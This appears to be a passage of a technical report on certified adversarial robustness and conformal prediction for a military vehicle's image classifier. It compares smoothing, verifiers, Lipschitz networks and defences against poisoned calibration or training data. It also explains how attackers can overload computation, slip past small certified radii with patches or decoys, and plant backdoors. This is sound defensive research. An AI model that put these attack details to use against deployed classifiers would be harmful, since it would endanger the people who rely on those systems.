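The surrogate can overestimate the vote share, so a conformal step corrects its predictions. For each image in a held-out set, this step subtracts a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true vote share from the surrogate's prediction. It then takes a high quantile of these differences as an offset δ. If the surrogate predicts a share q for its top label on a new image, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), provided q − δ is above one half.

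On CIFAR-10, this certified the correct label for 70.3% of the images, compared with 70.9% for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies. It saved as much computation as the preparation had used after about 50,000 images, which is 28 minutes of video at 30 frames per second. Compared with methods that stop early, it needed about 200,000 images to do so. But the main comparison allowed a total error probability of 25%, which is far too high for the vehicle. Park and colleagues also tested limits of 10%, 5% and 1%.

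A more basic problem for a defender is that RRISE's proof doesn't cover the attacked images that the vehicle is meant to withstand. The offset is valid only if new images are exchangeable with the ones used to set it, and an altered image isn't. The surrogate is an ordinary network that receives the image without noise, so an attacker can look for a change that makes its prediction far too high. Standard smoothing, by contrast, samples around whatever image arrives, altered or not. An engineer can still use RRISE to assess, with little compute, how robust the classifier is on unaltered images.

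### Proxy certificates

ProxC was designed for attacked inputs. It needs 51 passes for an ImageNet image at r = 0.14, 50 of them to choose the label. At 5 ms per pass, that would take 0.26 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for ordinary smoothing. With the full certificate as a fallback, the average would be 4.1 seconds. A simpler variant, ProxC-A, takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, so it needs only one pass.

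ProxC saves computation but rejects more images than ordinary smoothing, especially at larger radii. It approved 46% of the images at r = 0.25 and 29% at r = 0.5, while ordinary smoothing certified 65% and 55%. The more images ProxC rejects, the more often the fallback runs. Across the radii that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the version with the fallback was between 1.3 and 3.8 times as fast as full smoothing.

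ProxC can also approve a label that was wrong before any attack. At r = 0.14, ProxC approved 56.1% of the images, and 48.5% of all images were both approved and correctly labelled, so about one in seven approved labels was wrong. A prediction set comes with a guarantee about the true label, which ProxC doesn't provide. Voráček, RRISE and ProxC all certify single predictions, and their published experiments don't show the same savings for conformal sets.

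### Making the computer work harder

If a method runs more passes on doubtful images, an attacker can also try to increase the number of passes. With early stopping, the attacker can try to move a label's vote share close to the required value, which can raise the number of copies needed from 45 to thousands. The certificate only partly limits this. At r/σ = 0.5, a share of 0.05 can rise to no more than 0.13, and excluding the label would still take only about 90 copies. But a share of 0.55 can fall to 0.35, so the attacker can place it right at the requirement of 0.38, and sampling might never determine whether the label meets it.

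With its fallback, ProxC needs at most 2,001 passes for a rejected image. If the proxy looks only at the highest class probability on one noisy copy, the smoothing certificate also limits the average number of passes. At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an attack could raise the rejection rate from 44% to at most 55%, which would increase the average number of passes by about a quarter. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who ignores the budget and puts confusing objects in front of the camera, since the system might reject nearly every image.

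Capping BinCP at 150 copies per image limits processing time to 0.75 seconds per image at 5 ms per pass, even under attack. Labels still undecided at the cap stay in the set, so an attempt to overload the computer leads to larger sets and more abstentions instead. The computer must still be fast enough to run all 150 passes on every image, because an attacker can make every image reach the cap. Early stopping therefore saves energy when there is no attack, but it doesn't allow a smaller computer. RCP1 always takes one pass per object, so an attacker can increase its load only by adding objects.

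## Do methods that need no random sampling do better?

If the defender could bound how far scores move within the attacker's ball without smoothing them, the vehicle would need no noisy copies or sampling margins, and the same image would always give the same prediction set. The defender can get such a bound either by analysing a finished network or by building one whose scores can't change quickly. So far, both methods have been tested mainly against much smaller attacks than smoothing has.

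### Bounding the scores with a verifier

A neural-network verifier takes a network and a ball of inputs and computes a lower and an upper bound on each output. The simplest kind computes intervals layer by layer, starting from the range of each pixel value. For example, a ReLU neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, so if its input lies between −0.2 and 0.3, its output lies between 0 and 0.3.

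These bounds are valid but often loose. If a value v lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and a later layer computes v − v, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. An exact verifier treats each ReLU that could be on or off as two cases, so 40 undecided ReLUs can produce about a trillion combinations. CROWN, a widely used verifier, is a compromise that encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting linear formulas through the network, so v − v cancels.

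Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, combined verifiers with conformal prediction in a method called VRCP. It has two versions:

- VRCP-I uses test-time bounds, so it runs the verifier on each new image. If the threshold is 0.10 and the verifier proves that "car" can't score above 0.09 anywhere in the ball, car stays out.
- VRCP-C uses calibration-time bounds, so the vehicle needs only one ordinary forward pass per image.

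The earlier proofs for these bounds still apply when the verifier replaces the smoothing certificate. Since they hold for any valid bound, VRCP works for every norm the verifier supports, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It also works for numerical predictions. In one simulated game with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, attacks reduced vanilla coverage to 74.5%, while VRCP-C kept coverage at 96.6% with intervals about 64% longer.

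Verifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 0.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so an engineer could calibrate VRCP-C on 99 images in under a minute. VRCP-I would need to run the verifier on the embedded device, and even half a second per image is too slow for video.

### The comparison with RSCP+

Jeary and colleagues compared VRCP with RSCP+ on CIFAR-10, using 1,024 noisy copies, a noise level of 0.06 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.03. The table gives the results under PGD attacks for a 90% coverage target.

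| Method | Coverage under attack | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 87.8% | 1.72 |
| RSCP+ | 100% | 10 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3% | 8.36 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6% | 4.45 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5% | 5.02 |

This radius is so small that an attacker can change only 58 of the image's 3,072 values by one brightness step each. PGD lowered the vanilla method's coverage by only about two percentage points, yet VRCP added around three labels per image to protect against it. Both of VRCP's averages are above the vehicle's limit of three labels.

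RSCP+ with PTT seems to have lost mainly because it was unreliable. In Jeary and colleagues' plot for a radius of 0.02, its sets were reasonable for some random splits of the data and trivial for others. The published averages and confidence intervals suggest the same at 0.03, where they are consistent with about three quarters of the splits giving ten labels and the rest averaging about 3.5, fewer than VRCP. On CIFAR-100 at 0.02, PTT averaged 26.4 labels and VRCP-I 22.5. The published figures there are consistent with PTT giving trivial sets on about a fifth of the splits and averaging near ten labels on the others.

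The base model also put smoothing at a disadvantage. It was a small network with two convolutional and two linear layers, it was 76.5% accurate, and it wasn't trained on noisy or attacked images. With a ResNet trained on noisy images, BinCP averaged 1.48 labels at twice the radius (r = 0.06), though it needed 2,000 copies.

For the ℓ∞ norm, Jeary and colleagues used a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, and VRCP's sets averaged 2.26 to 2.34 labels. If the vehicle's camera stores whole brightness steps, an attacker who edits the stored image can't make a change that small, so the robust guarantee adds nothing to the vanilla one.

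On larger networks, exact verification takes too long, and the errors of approximate methods accumulate from layer to layer. α-CROWN, a slower refinement of CROWN, took 7.2 seconds per image on a CIFAR-100 network with only three convolutional layers. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests in which CROWN itself ran out of memory on a network with 10.7 million parameters.

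### Networks with a maximum slope

Massena and colleagues instead use networks whose sensitivity to input changes is easy to bound. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L · d. For a chain of layers, the product of their constants is a valid constant for the whole network. In an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large to be useful. A Lipschitz-by-design network constrains the weights during training so that no layer can increase distances, which keeps the product at 1. The trained weights can be exported as ordinary weights, so the constraint adds no computing time on the vehicle.

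In such a network, an attack with ℓ2 budget r can move each label's logit by at most r. Conformal prediction then becomes very simple. Let t be the k-th smallest true-label logit in the calibration set. The robust set is

C_r(x̃) = { y : f_y(x̃) ≥ t − r }.

If t is 1.20 and r is 0.25, the vehicle returns every label with a logit of at least 0.95. This takes one forward pass. Because the certificate is again a fixed shift, the set for an attacked image lies inside the clean image's set for radius 2r, which limits inflation as before.

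Massena and colleagues' method, lip-rcp, passes each logit through a sigmoid with temperature T before calibration. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/(4T), so the score can move by at most r/(4T). They also give a tighter bound, which shifts the logit before applying the sigmoid. The sigmoid then has no effect on the sets, because it preserves the order of the logits, and the rule reduces to the one above. Ordinary class probabilities give larger sets, since the bound has to allow for one logit rising by r while all the others fall by r. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.03, sets averaged 2.38 labels with class probabilities and 1.72 with the sigmoid score.

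The constraint limits what the network can learn. If pictures of a truck and a bus are a distance of 3 apart, their "truck" logits can differ by at most 3. Massena and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of the same network with and without the constraint. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was 72.6% accurate, with vanilla sets of 2.07 labels, while an ordinary ResNet-50 had vanilla sets of 1.09 labels. Their network with robust sets of 1.72 labels must have been better than the 72.6% one, so the constraint's effect on accuracy depends heavily on architecture and training. Training took 10% to 20% longer in a small test. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, which rules out ordinary vision transformers.

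Low-precision arithmetic needs more care here than with smoothing. Rounding makes a network's output jump slightly, so the slope limit no longer holds exactly. If 8-bit conversion can shift a logit by up to e, an attack that could change the original network's logit by up to r can change the converted network's logit by up to r + 2e. With r = 0.03 and e = 0.02, the allowance more than doubles, to 0.07. The engineer would also have to prove that e holds for all inputs rather than measure it on a few images.

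### Does smoothing lose at small radii?

Massena and colleagues report smaller sets than those of VRCP and the smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. But each method had a different base model. CAS ran on ResNet-50 networks, apparently with ordinary training, and used 1,024 copies, though its sets become much larger below about 2,000. They also tried a noise-trained network on CIFAR-10, but with only 64 copies, and every set was trivial.

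Massena and colleagues also ran CAS and lip-rcp on one shared CIFAR-10 network at r = 0.03. CAS averaged 2.30 labels and took 2,615 seconds per run, while lip-rcp averaged 1.89 labels and took 10 seconds. Sharing a network removes the difference between models, but this one was a Lipschitz network, and the noise level was fixed at 0.06. They acknowledge that tuning the noise level could improve the result for CAS. BinCP averaged 1.48 labels at r = 0.06, which suggests that a well-prepared smoothing method can produce smaller sets even at twice the radius.

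If a vehicle can run only one pass per image, the choice is between lip-rcp and RCP1. Their published CIFAR-10 results use different radii. RCP1's best average set size is 2.16 labels at r = 0.06, and lip-rcp's is 1.72 at r = 0.03. Lipschitz networks, which lip-rcp uses, could well give smaller sets than RCP1 at the smaller radius.

On ImageNet, smoothing does clearly better. Lip-rcp averaged 111 labels at r = 0.02, which allows an attacker to change 26 of an image's roughly 150,000 values by one brightness step. RCP1 averaged 14 labels at the larger r = 0.06. Lip-rcp's coverage was 97.4%, so the logits are apparently so close together that even a tiny allowance admits many labels. Lip-rcp looked much better in Massena and colleagues' ImageNet comparison because it was compared with CAS, which returned all 1,000 labels.

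The fairest test would give each method the best network of a given size, then compare sets at the same radius and number of passes. It should include radii of 0.25 and above, where BinCP and RCP1 still give informative sets on CIFAR-10. Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work.

### Keeping vanilla sets and bounding the damage

An engineer can also keep the vanilla sets and calculate the lowest coverage that an attack could cause, which was 64% in the earlier example. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in Gendler and colleagues' proof of this kind of bound. The rank argument requires a rank chosen in advance, but the rank of the lowest safe score (a score of 0.40 in the example) depends on the same calibration scores that determined the threshold. So 64% is an estimate, and so are the minimum coverages that Gendler and colleagues calculated for their datasets. Zargarbashi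 and colleagues made the same mistake in their work on CAS.

The correction uses a separate evaluation set of m labelled images and, for a Lipschitz network, needs one forward pass per image. If the true label's logit is f_y and the threshold is t, no attack smaller than f_y − t can remove the label from the prediction set. The share of evaluation images for which this difference is at least r estimates the lowest possible coverage under attacks of size up to r. An exact binomial bound, such as Clopper–Pearson, then accounts for the limited number of images.

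Massena and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds of this kind that hold for all radii at once with probability 1 − δ. They divide δ among 2(m − 1) separate bounds and allow 1/m for the gaps between them. If the true label is safe at r = 0.1 on 84% of 5,000 evaluation images and δ = 0.0001, coverage is at least about 81% for every attack within that radius. This figure applies to the threshold on that particular vehicle, whereas the usual guarantee averages over calibration sets. The engineer can calculate the minimum coverage for any other radius from the same 5,000 numbers.

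The theorem also works with bounds from a verifier. On CIFAR-10, the verifier CROWN, used with a smaller network, gave more pessimistic bounds than the Lipschitz network did.

### Most changes instead of all

Probabilistically robust conformal prediction, which Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2023, can produce smaller sets because it guarantees coverage for only a chosen proportion of random changes. For each calibration image, it computes the true label's score under many such changes and takes a low quantile. The threshold is a quantile of these quantiles. Jeary and colleagues point out that the changes have to come from a specified distribution, while VRCP covers every change in the ball. The sampling happens during calibration, so the vehicle needs only one pass.

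This guarantee is reasonable for sensor noise but weak against an attacker. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so a random change of length r typically moves it only about r/55 in the direction that hurts the classifier most. At r = 0.5, that is 0.009. An attacker can move the image the full 0.5 in that direction, so a method that covers 99.9% of random changes may still fail on the one the attacker chooses.

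### Training and calibrating against known attacks

Adversarial training can shrink the sets under much larger changes, but without a proof for untested attacks. Liu and colleagues developed a version for conformal prediction that changes the training loss in two ways. It penalises spread-out class probabilities, and it gives more weight to images whose true label is close to the top of the ranking without being first. The weight is

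1 + p(rank; a, b),

where p is the density of a Beta distribution and the rank is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With ten classes, a = 1.1 and b = 5, an image has weight 1 if its true label comes first, about 4.3 if it comes second and 3.2 if it comes third. The weight then falls back almost to 1 for the last place. Training thus concentrates on images where a small improvement could remove several wrong labels from the set.

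Liu and colleagues tested models with an ℓ∞ budget of eight brightness steps, using AutoAttack on both the calibration and the test images. The benefit was small with ten classes and larger with more classes. On CIFAR-10, prediction sets averaged 2.54 labels with standard adversarial training and 2.45 with the added penalty for spread-out probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the weighting reduced the average from 14.29 to 11.61. Coverage moved closer to 90%, which may explain part of the reduction, and single-label accuracy fell. In Bao and colleagues' comparison, training against OPSA likewise gave the smallest sets.

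An ℓ∞ budget of eight steps includes changes with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, nearly sixty times VRCP's radius of 0.03. These set sizes look impressive for such a large budget, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the defender has to know the attack to run it on the calibration images.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, examine what happens when the defender gets the strength wrong. Calibrating with a stronger attack lowers the threshold, so coverage rises along with it. If the engineer accepts coverage within β of the target, their approximation gives a range of test-time attack strengths with length

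β / (‖∇f‖ · g).

Here ‖∇f‖ is how quickly the true label's probability changes with the image, and g is the density of true-label scores at the threshold. The range is wide if the scores change slowly and few are close to the threshold. Attacks weaker than those in the range give needlessly large sets, and stronger attacks push coverage below the accepted band.

Qian and Xing calibrated with ℓ∞ attacks of eight and sixteen brightness steps and aimed for coverage between 88% and 92%. As predicted, coverage stayed in that band over a continuous range of attack strengths. But the range was wider for the stronger calibration attack, whereas under the formula it should only shift. This isn't very surprising, because the formula assumes small attacks. A more serious limitation is that they used FGSM, the weak single-step attack, for both calibration and testing. The results therefore show tolerance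 to a different strength of the same attack, but an attacker can also choose a different algorithm.

In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) calibrated language models for network intrusion detection on traffic with random changes to the features that an attacker controls. This provably restores coverage against new random changes from the same source, but an attacker who repeatedly queried the model's score for the true label reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points.

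### Scoring only what the attacker can't alter

Li handles this stronger attacker by removing everything the attacker can influence from the score. In network traffic, an attacker can change the number of packets sent or the duration of a connection, but some features depend only on the remote computer or the network. If the score uses only those features, the attack changes neither the score nor the prediction set, so coverage under attack equals vanilla coverage, however large the attacker's change.

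The defender also has to exclude features computed from the ones under attack, such as a rate derived from packet count and duration. Li finds these dependencies automatically by changing the controllable features and checking which others respond. In 180 attack attempts on three language models, the remaining features never changed. Leaving the derived features in consistently reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The protection lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 points.

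The idea doesn't transfer directly to the vehicle's camera, because the attacker in this threat model can alter every pixel, leaving no clean input to score. It could work if the vehicle had a second sensor, such as a radar, and the attacker could reach only the camera. The prediction set would then have to come from the radar alone, since the attacker could still manipulate any score that used the image.

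The table compares these methods with BinCP and RCP1. Radii are for the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise, and the figures in brackets are average set sizes at a 90% target. The results come from different models, so they don't rank the methods under equal conditions. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Access to the model | Retraining | Passes per input | Norm | Radius reached | Promise |
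|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRCP-C | Weights | None | 1 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 0.03 (5.0) | Every change in the ball |
| VRCP-I | Weights | None | 1 verifier run | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 0.03 (4.5) | Every change in the ball |
| Lipschitz network | Weights | Yes, with special layers | 1 | ℓ2 | 0.03 (1.7 to 1.9) | Every change in the ball |
| BinCP | Outputs | Advisable, with noise | 2,000 (150 with larger sets) | ℓ1, ℓ2 | 0.75 (4.3) | Every change, apart from sampling error |
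| RCP1 | Outputs | Advisable, with noise | 1 | ℓ2 | 0.5 (5.3) | Every change, averaged over fresh noise |
| Probabilistic robustness | Outputs | None | 1 | Set by the chosen distribution | – | Most random changes |
| Adversarial training for small sets | Weights | Yes | 1 | ℓ∞ in tests | 8 brightness steps (2.3 to 2.5) | The attack used in calibration |
| Calibration on attacked images | Weights, for gradients | Optional | 1 | ℓ∞ in tests | A range around 8 or 16 brightness steps | Approximate coverage under one type of attack |
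| Invariant scores | Choice of input features | Needs a model for the remaining features | 1 | Any | Unlimited, for network traffic | Every change to the excluded features |

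## Which attacks fall outside the certified radius?

A certified radius of 0.25 covers very few of the changes an attacker can make to an image. Within that radius, an attacker can change every value in the vehicle's 32 by 32 images by about one brightness step, or a single pixel by 37 steps in each colour. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so spreading the change evenly would alter each value by only 0.16 of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The attacker could instead change about 4,000 values, or 3% of the total, by one whole step each.

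If all d values of an image change by δ, the ℓ2 length of the change is δ√d. The table applies this to some typical changes, scaled so that each covers the same share of both images.

| Change | ℓ2 length at 32 × 32 | ℓ2 length at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one brightness step | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Every value moves by eight steps | 1.7 | 12 |
| The whole image darkens by 5% of the range | 2.8 | 19 |
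| A medium-contrast edge moves by 1/32 of the image width | 3.9 | 27 |
| A patch on 2.4% of the area changes each value by half the range | 4.3 | 30 |

Only the smallest change in the table falls within a radius of 0.25, and only on the small image. *Position* gives the general rule for an attacker who uses a different norm from the certificate. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers ℓ1 changes up to r, but ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. For r = 0.25, the ℓ∞ limit is 1.15 steps on the small image and 0.16 on the large one, far below the eight steps common in tests of adversarial training.

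The vehicle would need a radius of 1.74 to cover eight steps on the small image. With σ = 0.5 and the earlier settings, BinCP would need more than 20,000 copies of each image before it could exclude any label, and RCP1 would need about a million calibration images. The radius needed on the large image would be 24 times the noise level.

Larger images tolerate more noise because a classifier can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels divides the noise by seven, so an engineer could use σ = 3.5 at 224 by 224 and certify a radius of 1.75. But that radius covers a change of only 1.15 steps in every value, the same as a radius of 0.25 on the small image, so the eight-step attack still exceeds it by the same factor.

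A claim of protection therefore needs to include the norm, the radius, the image size and the scale of the pixel values. "Robust to adversarial attacks" is too broad a description for any method in the preceding sections.

### Paint, patches and decoys

An attacker at the roadside can change what the camera sees but can't edit the stored image. These changes have to survive distance, weather and the angle of view, so they are usually large. A patch on the truck's side may cover only 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels, but if it changes their values by half the range, the change has an ℓ2 length 17 times a budget of 0.25. A camouflage net that changes 200 pixels by a fifth of the range has an ℓ2 length of 4.9. Even without an attack, if the vehicle's movement shifts the truck's outline by one pixel, a single edge 20 pixels tall can contribute 3.9.

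The certificate doesn't cover these cases, though the classifier may still get them right. An ordinary classifier is usually still correct after a one-pixel shift, for example. But the engineer can establish this only by testing, and a test covers only the paints, patches and angles tried.

An inflatable tank used as a decoy produces an unaltered image, but none of the vehicle's ten labels is correct for it. The engineer could add a "decoy" class, but the opponent chooses which decoys to place on the road and how many, so exchangeability can fail as it does when the season changes.

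The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019) introduced GARD, its programme on robust machine learning, with an example of a physical attack in which a self-driving car's model classified an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person could still read it easily. By 2024, DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, 2024).

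Its later programme, SABER, concentrates on testing. In the solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asks for tools that let a "red team" of friendly attackers test ground and air systems under operational conditions. The programme is relevant to the vehicle's classifier because it focuses on discriminative models rather than language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists three threats to military systems: data poisoning, physically constrained patches and theft of the model. Smoothing with a small ℓ2 radius does not address any of these threats.

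It is much less clear how well physical attacks work in the field. In its description of SABER, DARPA acknowledges that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's internals. The results may not carry over to military operations. An opponent's patch may fail in rain or at 300 m, but the engineer has no field measurements to estimate how often.

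### A certificate for patches

No published conformal method seems to have a certificate against patches. Bao and colleagues, who reviewed robust conformal methods in 2025, list smoothing, verification and bounds for altered calibration data, but nothing for patches. They also criticise existing methods for losing robustness when the type or size of the attack changes.

The general proof would cover such a method, because it holds for any valid bound on the scores. One could show the model only narrow strips of the image, as is done with single-label classifiers. Each strip could be four pixels wide, with one starting at each of the 32 columns and wrapping around at the edge. The model would classify each strip separately, and a label would get one vote for each strip on which its score reaches τ. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight of the 32 strips, however tall or bright it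 is.

BinCP's rule then applies here too. If calibration ensures that the true label gets at least 20 votes on 90% of clean images, the vehicle accepts every label with at least 12 votes. This takes 32 forward passes and uses no random noise, so there is no sampling error and nothing for the attacker to guess. However, the model has to recognise a truck from a strip four pixels wide, and the prediction sets could be very large. The certificate would also fail against camouflage, because camouflage touches nearly every strip.

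### Other noise for other attacks

Changing the noise changes the set of attacks that smoothing covers. Zargarbashi and colleagues adapt a recipe by Greg Yang and colleagues that turns many kinds of noise into a certificate for RCP1 or BinCP. It starts from Ω(p), the fastest rate at which a vote share of p can change as the image moves. Moving the share from p to p′ then takes a distance of at least

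∫ dt / Ω(t), with t running from p to p′.

The certificate is the furthest p′ that an attacker can reach by moving the input a distance r. For Gaussian noise, Ω(p) is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The integral of 1/Ω from p to p′ is σ(Φ⁻¹(p′) − Φ⁻¹(p)), and setting it equal to r gives the usual Gaussian certificate. For uniform noise between −λ and λ and an ℓ1 budget, Ω is 1/(2λ) for every p, which gives the fixed drop of r/(2λ) that BinCP uses.

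Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RCP1 with uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and report that it worked much as it does with Gaussian noise. But the formulas suggest that uniform noise suits BinCP better than RCP1. At a standard deviation of 0.5, a share can change by at most 0.58 per unit of distance with uniform noise. With Gaussian noise, the limit is 0.80 when the share is one half but only 0.35 when it is 0.9. Uniform noise therefore gives the tighter bound for BinCP, which works with shares around 0.6, but not for RCP1, which works with coverage above 90%. To guarantee 90% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.12, RCP1 has to calibrate at 96.9% with uniform noise and at 93.6% with Gaussian noise. With uniform noise, the calibration target reaches 100% at a radius of 0.17, and every set becomes trivial.

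Neither kind of noise suits binary data. Suppose the vehicle also had a sensor that reports a list of yes-or-no features, such as tracks or a hot engine, and an attacker could add one false detection. The defender can instead flip bits at random. Most entries in such lists are zeros, so flipping many of them would hide the real detections among false ones. In their work on CAS, Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore flip zeros and ones with different probabilities, and they count the bits an attacker may add separately from those an attacker may delete.

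For example, suppose the noise turns a zero into a one with a probability of 1% and a one into a zero with a probability of 60%. If the attacker adds one feature, its bit is zero in 99% of noisy copies of the clean list and 60% of noisy copies of the altered one. In the worst case, a function with a vote share of 0.60 has all its votes on copies where this bit is zero, because those copies become less likely under attack. The share then falls to 0.60 × 0.60/0.99 = 0.36. With more altered bits, the copies fall into more groups, but the number of groups is only one more than the number of permitted changes, and the calculation takes a few milliseconds.

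The defender has to search in the opposite direction, as with an attacker who can only darken pixels. If the attacker may add three bits and delete one, the defender considers deleting three and adding one. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this version on Cora-ML, a graph of research papers linked by citations, where the model predicts each paper's topic. CAS gave smaller sets than a version of RSCP that they adapted to the same noise, and its advantage grew with the radius.

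### Tampering with the calibration set

All these certificates assume that the calibration set is clean. An attacker who can edit its labels can make the vehicle reject true labels more often without changing any camera image. Suppose two of the 99 calibration images are hard ones whose true labels score below the threshold, which is the 10th smallest score. If the attacker relabels them with whatever the classifier prefers, high scores replace the two low ones, and the threshold rises to what was the 12th smallest score.

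The defender can choose a safe threshold without knowing which images the attacker changed. If the attacker changed at most two, at least eight of the ten lowest clean scores are still in the list. The 8th smallest score in the altered list is therefore a safe threshold, because it can't be higher than the 10th smallest clean score. In general, if the attacker changed up to k images, the defender moves the threshold k places down the ranking. With 99 images and a 90% target, the threshold starts at the 10th smallest score, so this simple count fails at k = 10, when no lower score is left.

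CAS computes a less conservative threshold, the lowest that the unaltered data could have given under any permitted set of k changes. It relies on each score having a limited range. For an altered label, the possible scores are those of the image's ten labels, and for an altered image they lie between the bounds that smoothing provides. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that includes yes-or-no choices, in this case whether the attacker changed each example. A standard solver takes a few minutes, and it runs only at calibration.

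The table shows Zargarbashi and colleagues' results for altered labels on CIFAR-10 with a target of 90%.

| Labels altered | Vanilla coverage after the attack | Robust coverage after the attack | Robust set size with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Protection against two altered labels adds about 0.2 labels per image, much less than protection against altered camera images does. But vanilla coverage falls by 3.8 percentage points, which is surprisingly large. Zargarbashi and colleagues generally calibrated on 100 to 150 images, where two altered labels should lower coverage by at most two points. This experiment may have used fewer images.

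Altering a few calibration images does little more harm than altering their labels. If the attacker may change three images, CAS sets average 1.84 labels at r = 0.12 and 1.76 at r = 0.25, including the finite-sample correction. The radius hardly matters here because three images can shift the threshold by at most three places in the ranking of scores, however much the attacker changes them. The radius matters much only when the attacker may alter the whole calibration set, because the defender then has to replace every score with its lower bound.

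An engineer can also protect against altered camera images, for example by taking the 8th smallest transformed score and then subtracting r/σ as in RSCP. But CAS guards only against lost coverage. An attacker who gives ten of the 99 images absurd labels can push the threshold close to zero, which makes the system abstain on everything.

### Tampering with the training data

Altered training data can't break average coverage by itself, since conformal prediction works with any classifier. But an attacker could still use it to plant a backdoor that makes the classifier label a tank as a bus whenever the tank carries a certain mark. If no calibration image carries the mark, calibration won't reveal the backdoor. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) adds that an attacker who knows the calibration images could train the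 model to behave differently on them, which would break exchangeability.

Each prediction set therefore needs its own guarantee that no permitted tampering can remove a label from it (coverage reliability) or add one (size reliability). The attacker may insert, delete or relabel a limited number of examples. Replacing an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, and the new image can be anything.

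Reliable prediction sets (RPS) is a method that limits the influence of each training example by dividing the data. It assigns each training image to one of 100 parts, using a fixed rule based on the sum of the image's pixel values, and trains a separate classifier on each part. A label's score depends on how many of the 100 classifiers vote for it. Inserting, deleting or relabelling one image affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

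RPS also divides the calibration set into, say, 22 parts, computes a threshold from each and obtains 22 prediction sets for every new image. For a 90% target, the final set includes a label only if at least 18 of them contain it. If an attacker can alter up to four calibration examples, a label in all 22 sets is guaranteed to stay, because at least 18 will still contain it. With five, no label has that guarantee. Adding a label is harder for the attacker, since a label in only two sets needs 16 more.

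On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, Scholten and Günnemann prove that more than 93% of the sets can't lose a label when four calibration examples are altered, and that more than 87% can't gain one even when 15 are altered. The sets averaged 0.94 labels, so some were empty. This part of the method needs only one forward pass per image, but dividing the calibration set into 22 parts requires at least 198 images, twice as many as the vehicle has.

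The coverage proof for this vote treats the 22 sets as independent, but they all concern the same image, and an image that is hard for one threshold is usually hard for the others. With 99 calibration images in each part and ordinary 90% thresholds, the 18-vote rule gives coverage of about 88% if no scores tie. Scholten and Günnemann measured 90.2% in their setup, which uses a slightly more cautious threshold formula. An engineer should check coverage on separate images before relying on the theorem.

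Protection against altered training data is much weaker and requires more computation. With 100 classifiers, the sets averaged 3.18 labels, above the vehicle's limit of three. If the attacker can alter four training images, only about 34% of the sets are certain to keep all their labels. If the attacker can alter three training and three calibration examples, about 31% are, and the sets average 3.41 labels. The vehicle would also have to run 100 classifiers on every image, which takes half a second at 5 ms each.

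### Is a small radius worth certifying?

*Position* argues that small certificates often fail to cover changes that people can't see, and that an attacker can avoid them by switching to another norm or rotating the image. It warns that the word "guarantee" may then persuade users to neglect other defences, and calls the likely result security theatre.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues, in effect, that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for a classifier in a security-critical system. A certificate also ends the cycle in which each new defence is followed by a new attack, at least for attacks within the certified radius.

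Gendler and colleagues' attack on vanilla conformal prediction supports the minimum-requirement argument, since an ℓ2 budget of only 0.125 removed most of the coverage on CIFAR-10. Qian and Xing chose ℓ∞ attacks on the grounds that comparable ℓ2 attacks leave an undefended model's accuracy high. This need not contradict the CIFAR-10 result, because they used a single-step attack, which is far weaker than an iterated one at the same radius.

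*Position* also objects that a single-label certificate shows that the answer is stable but not that it is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% confidence gets a certificate for every image. An attacked image can also get a certificate for its wrong label. This objection applies less to conformal prediction, because robust coverage concerns the true label, so a classifier that ignores the image would get large sets. It still applies to the individual set, because a robust set doesn't show whether someone has altered the image.

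*Position* also warns that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples can't be, and recommends restricting access to them. BinCP's single certificate is little help to an attacker because it contains no information about any particular image. The vote shares do contain such information, so the vehicle shouldn't transmit them.

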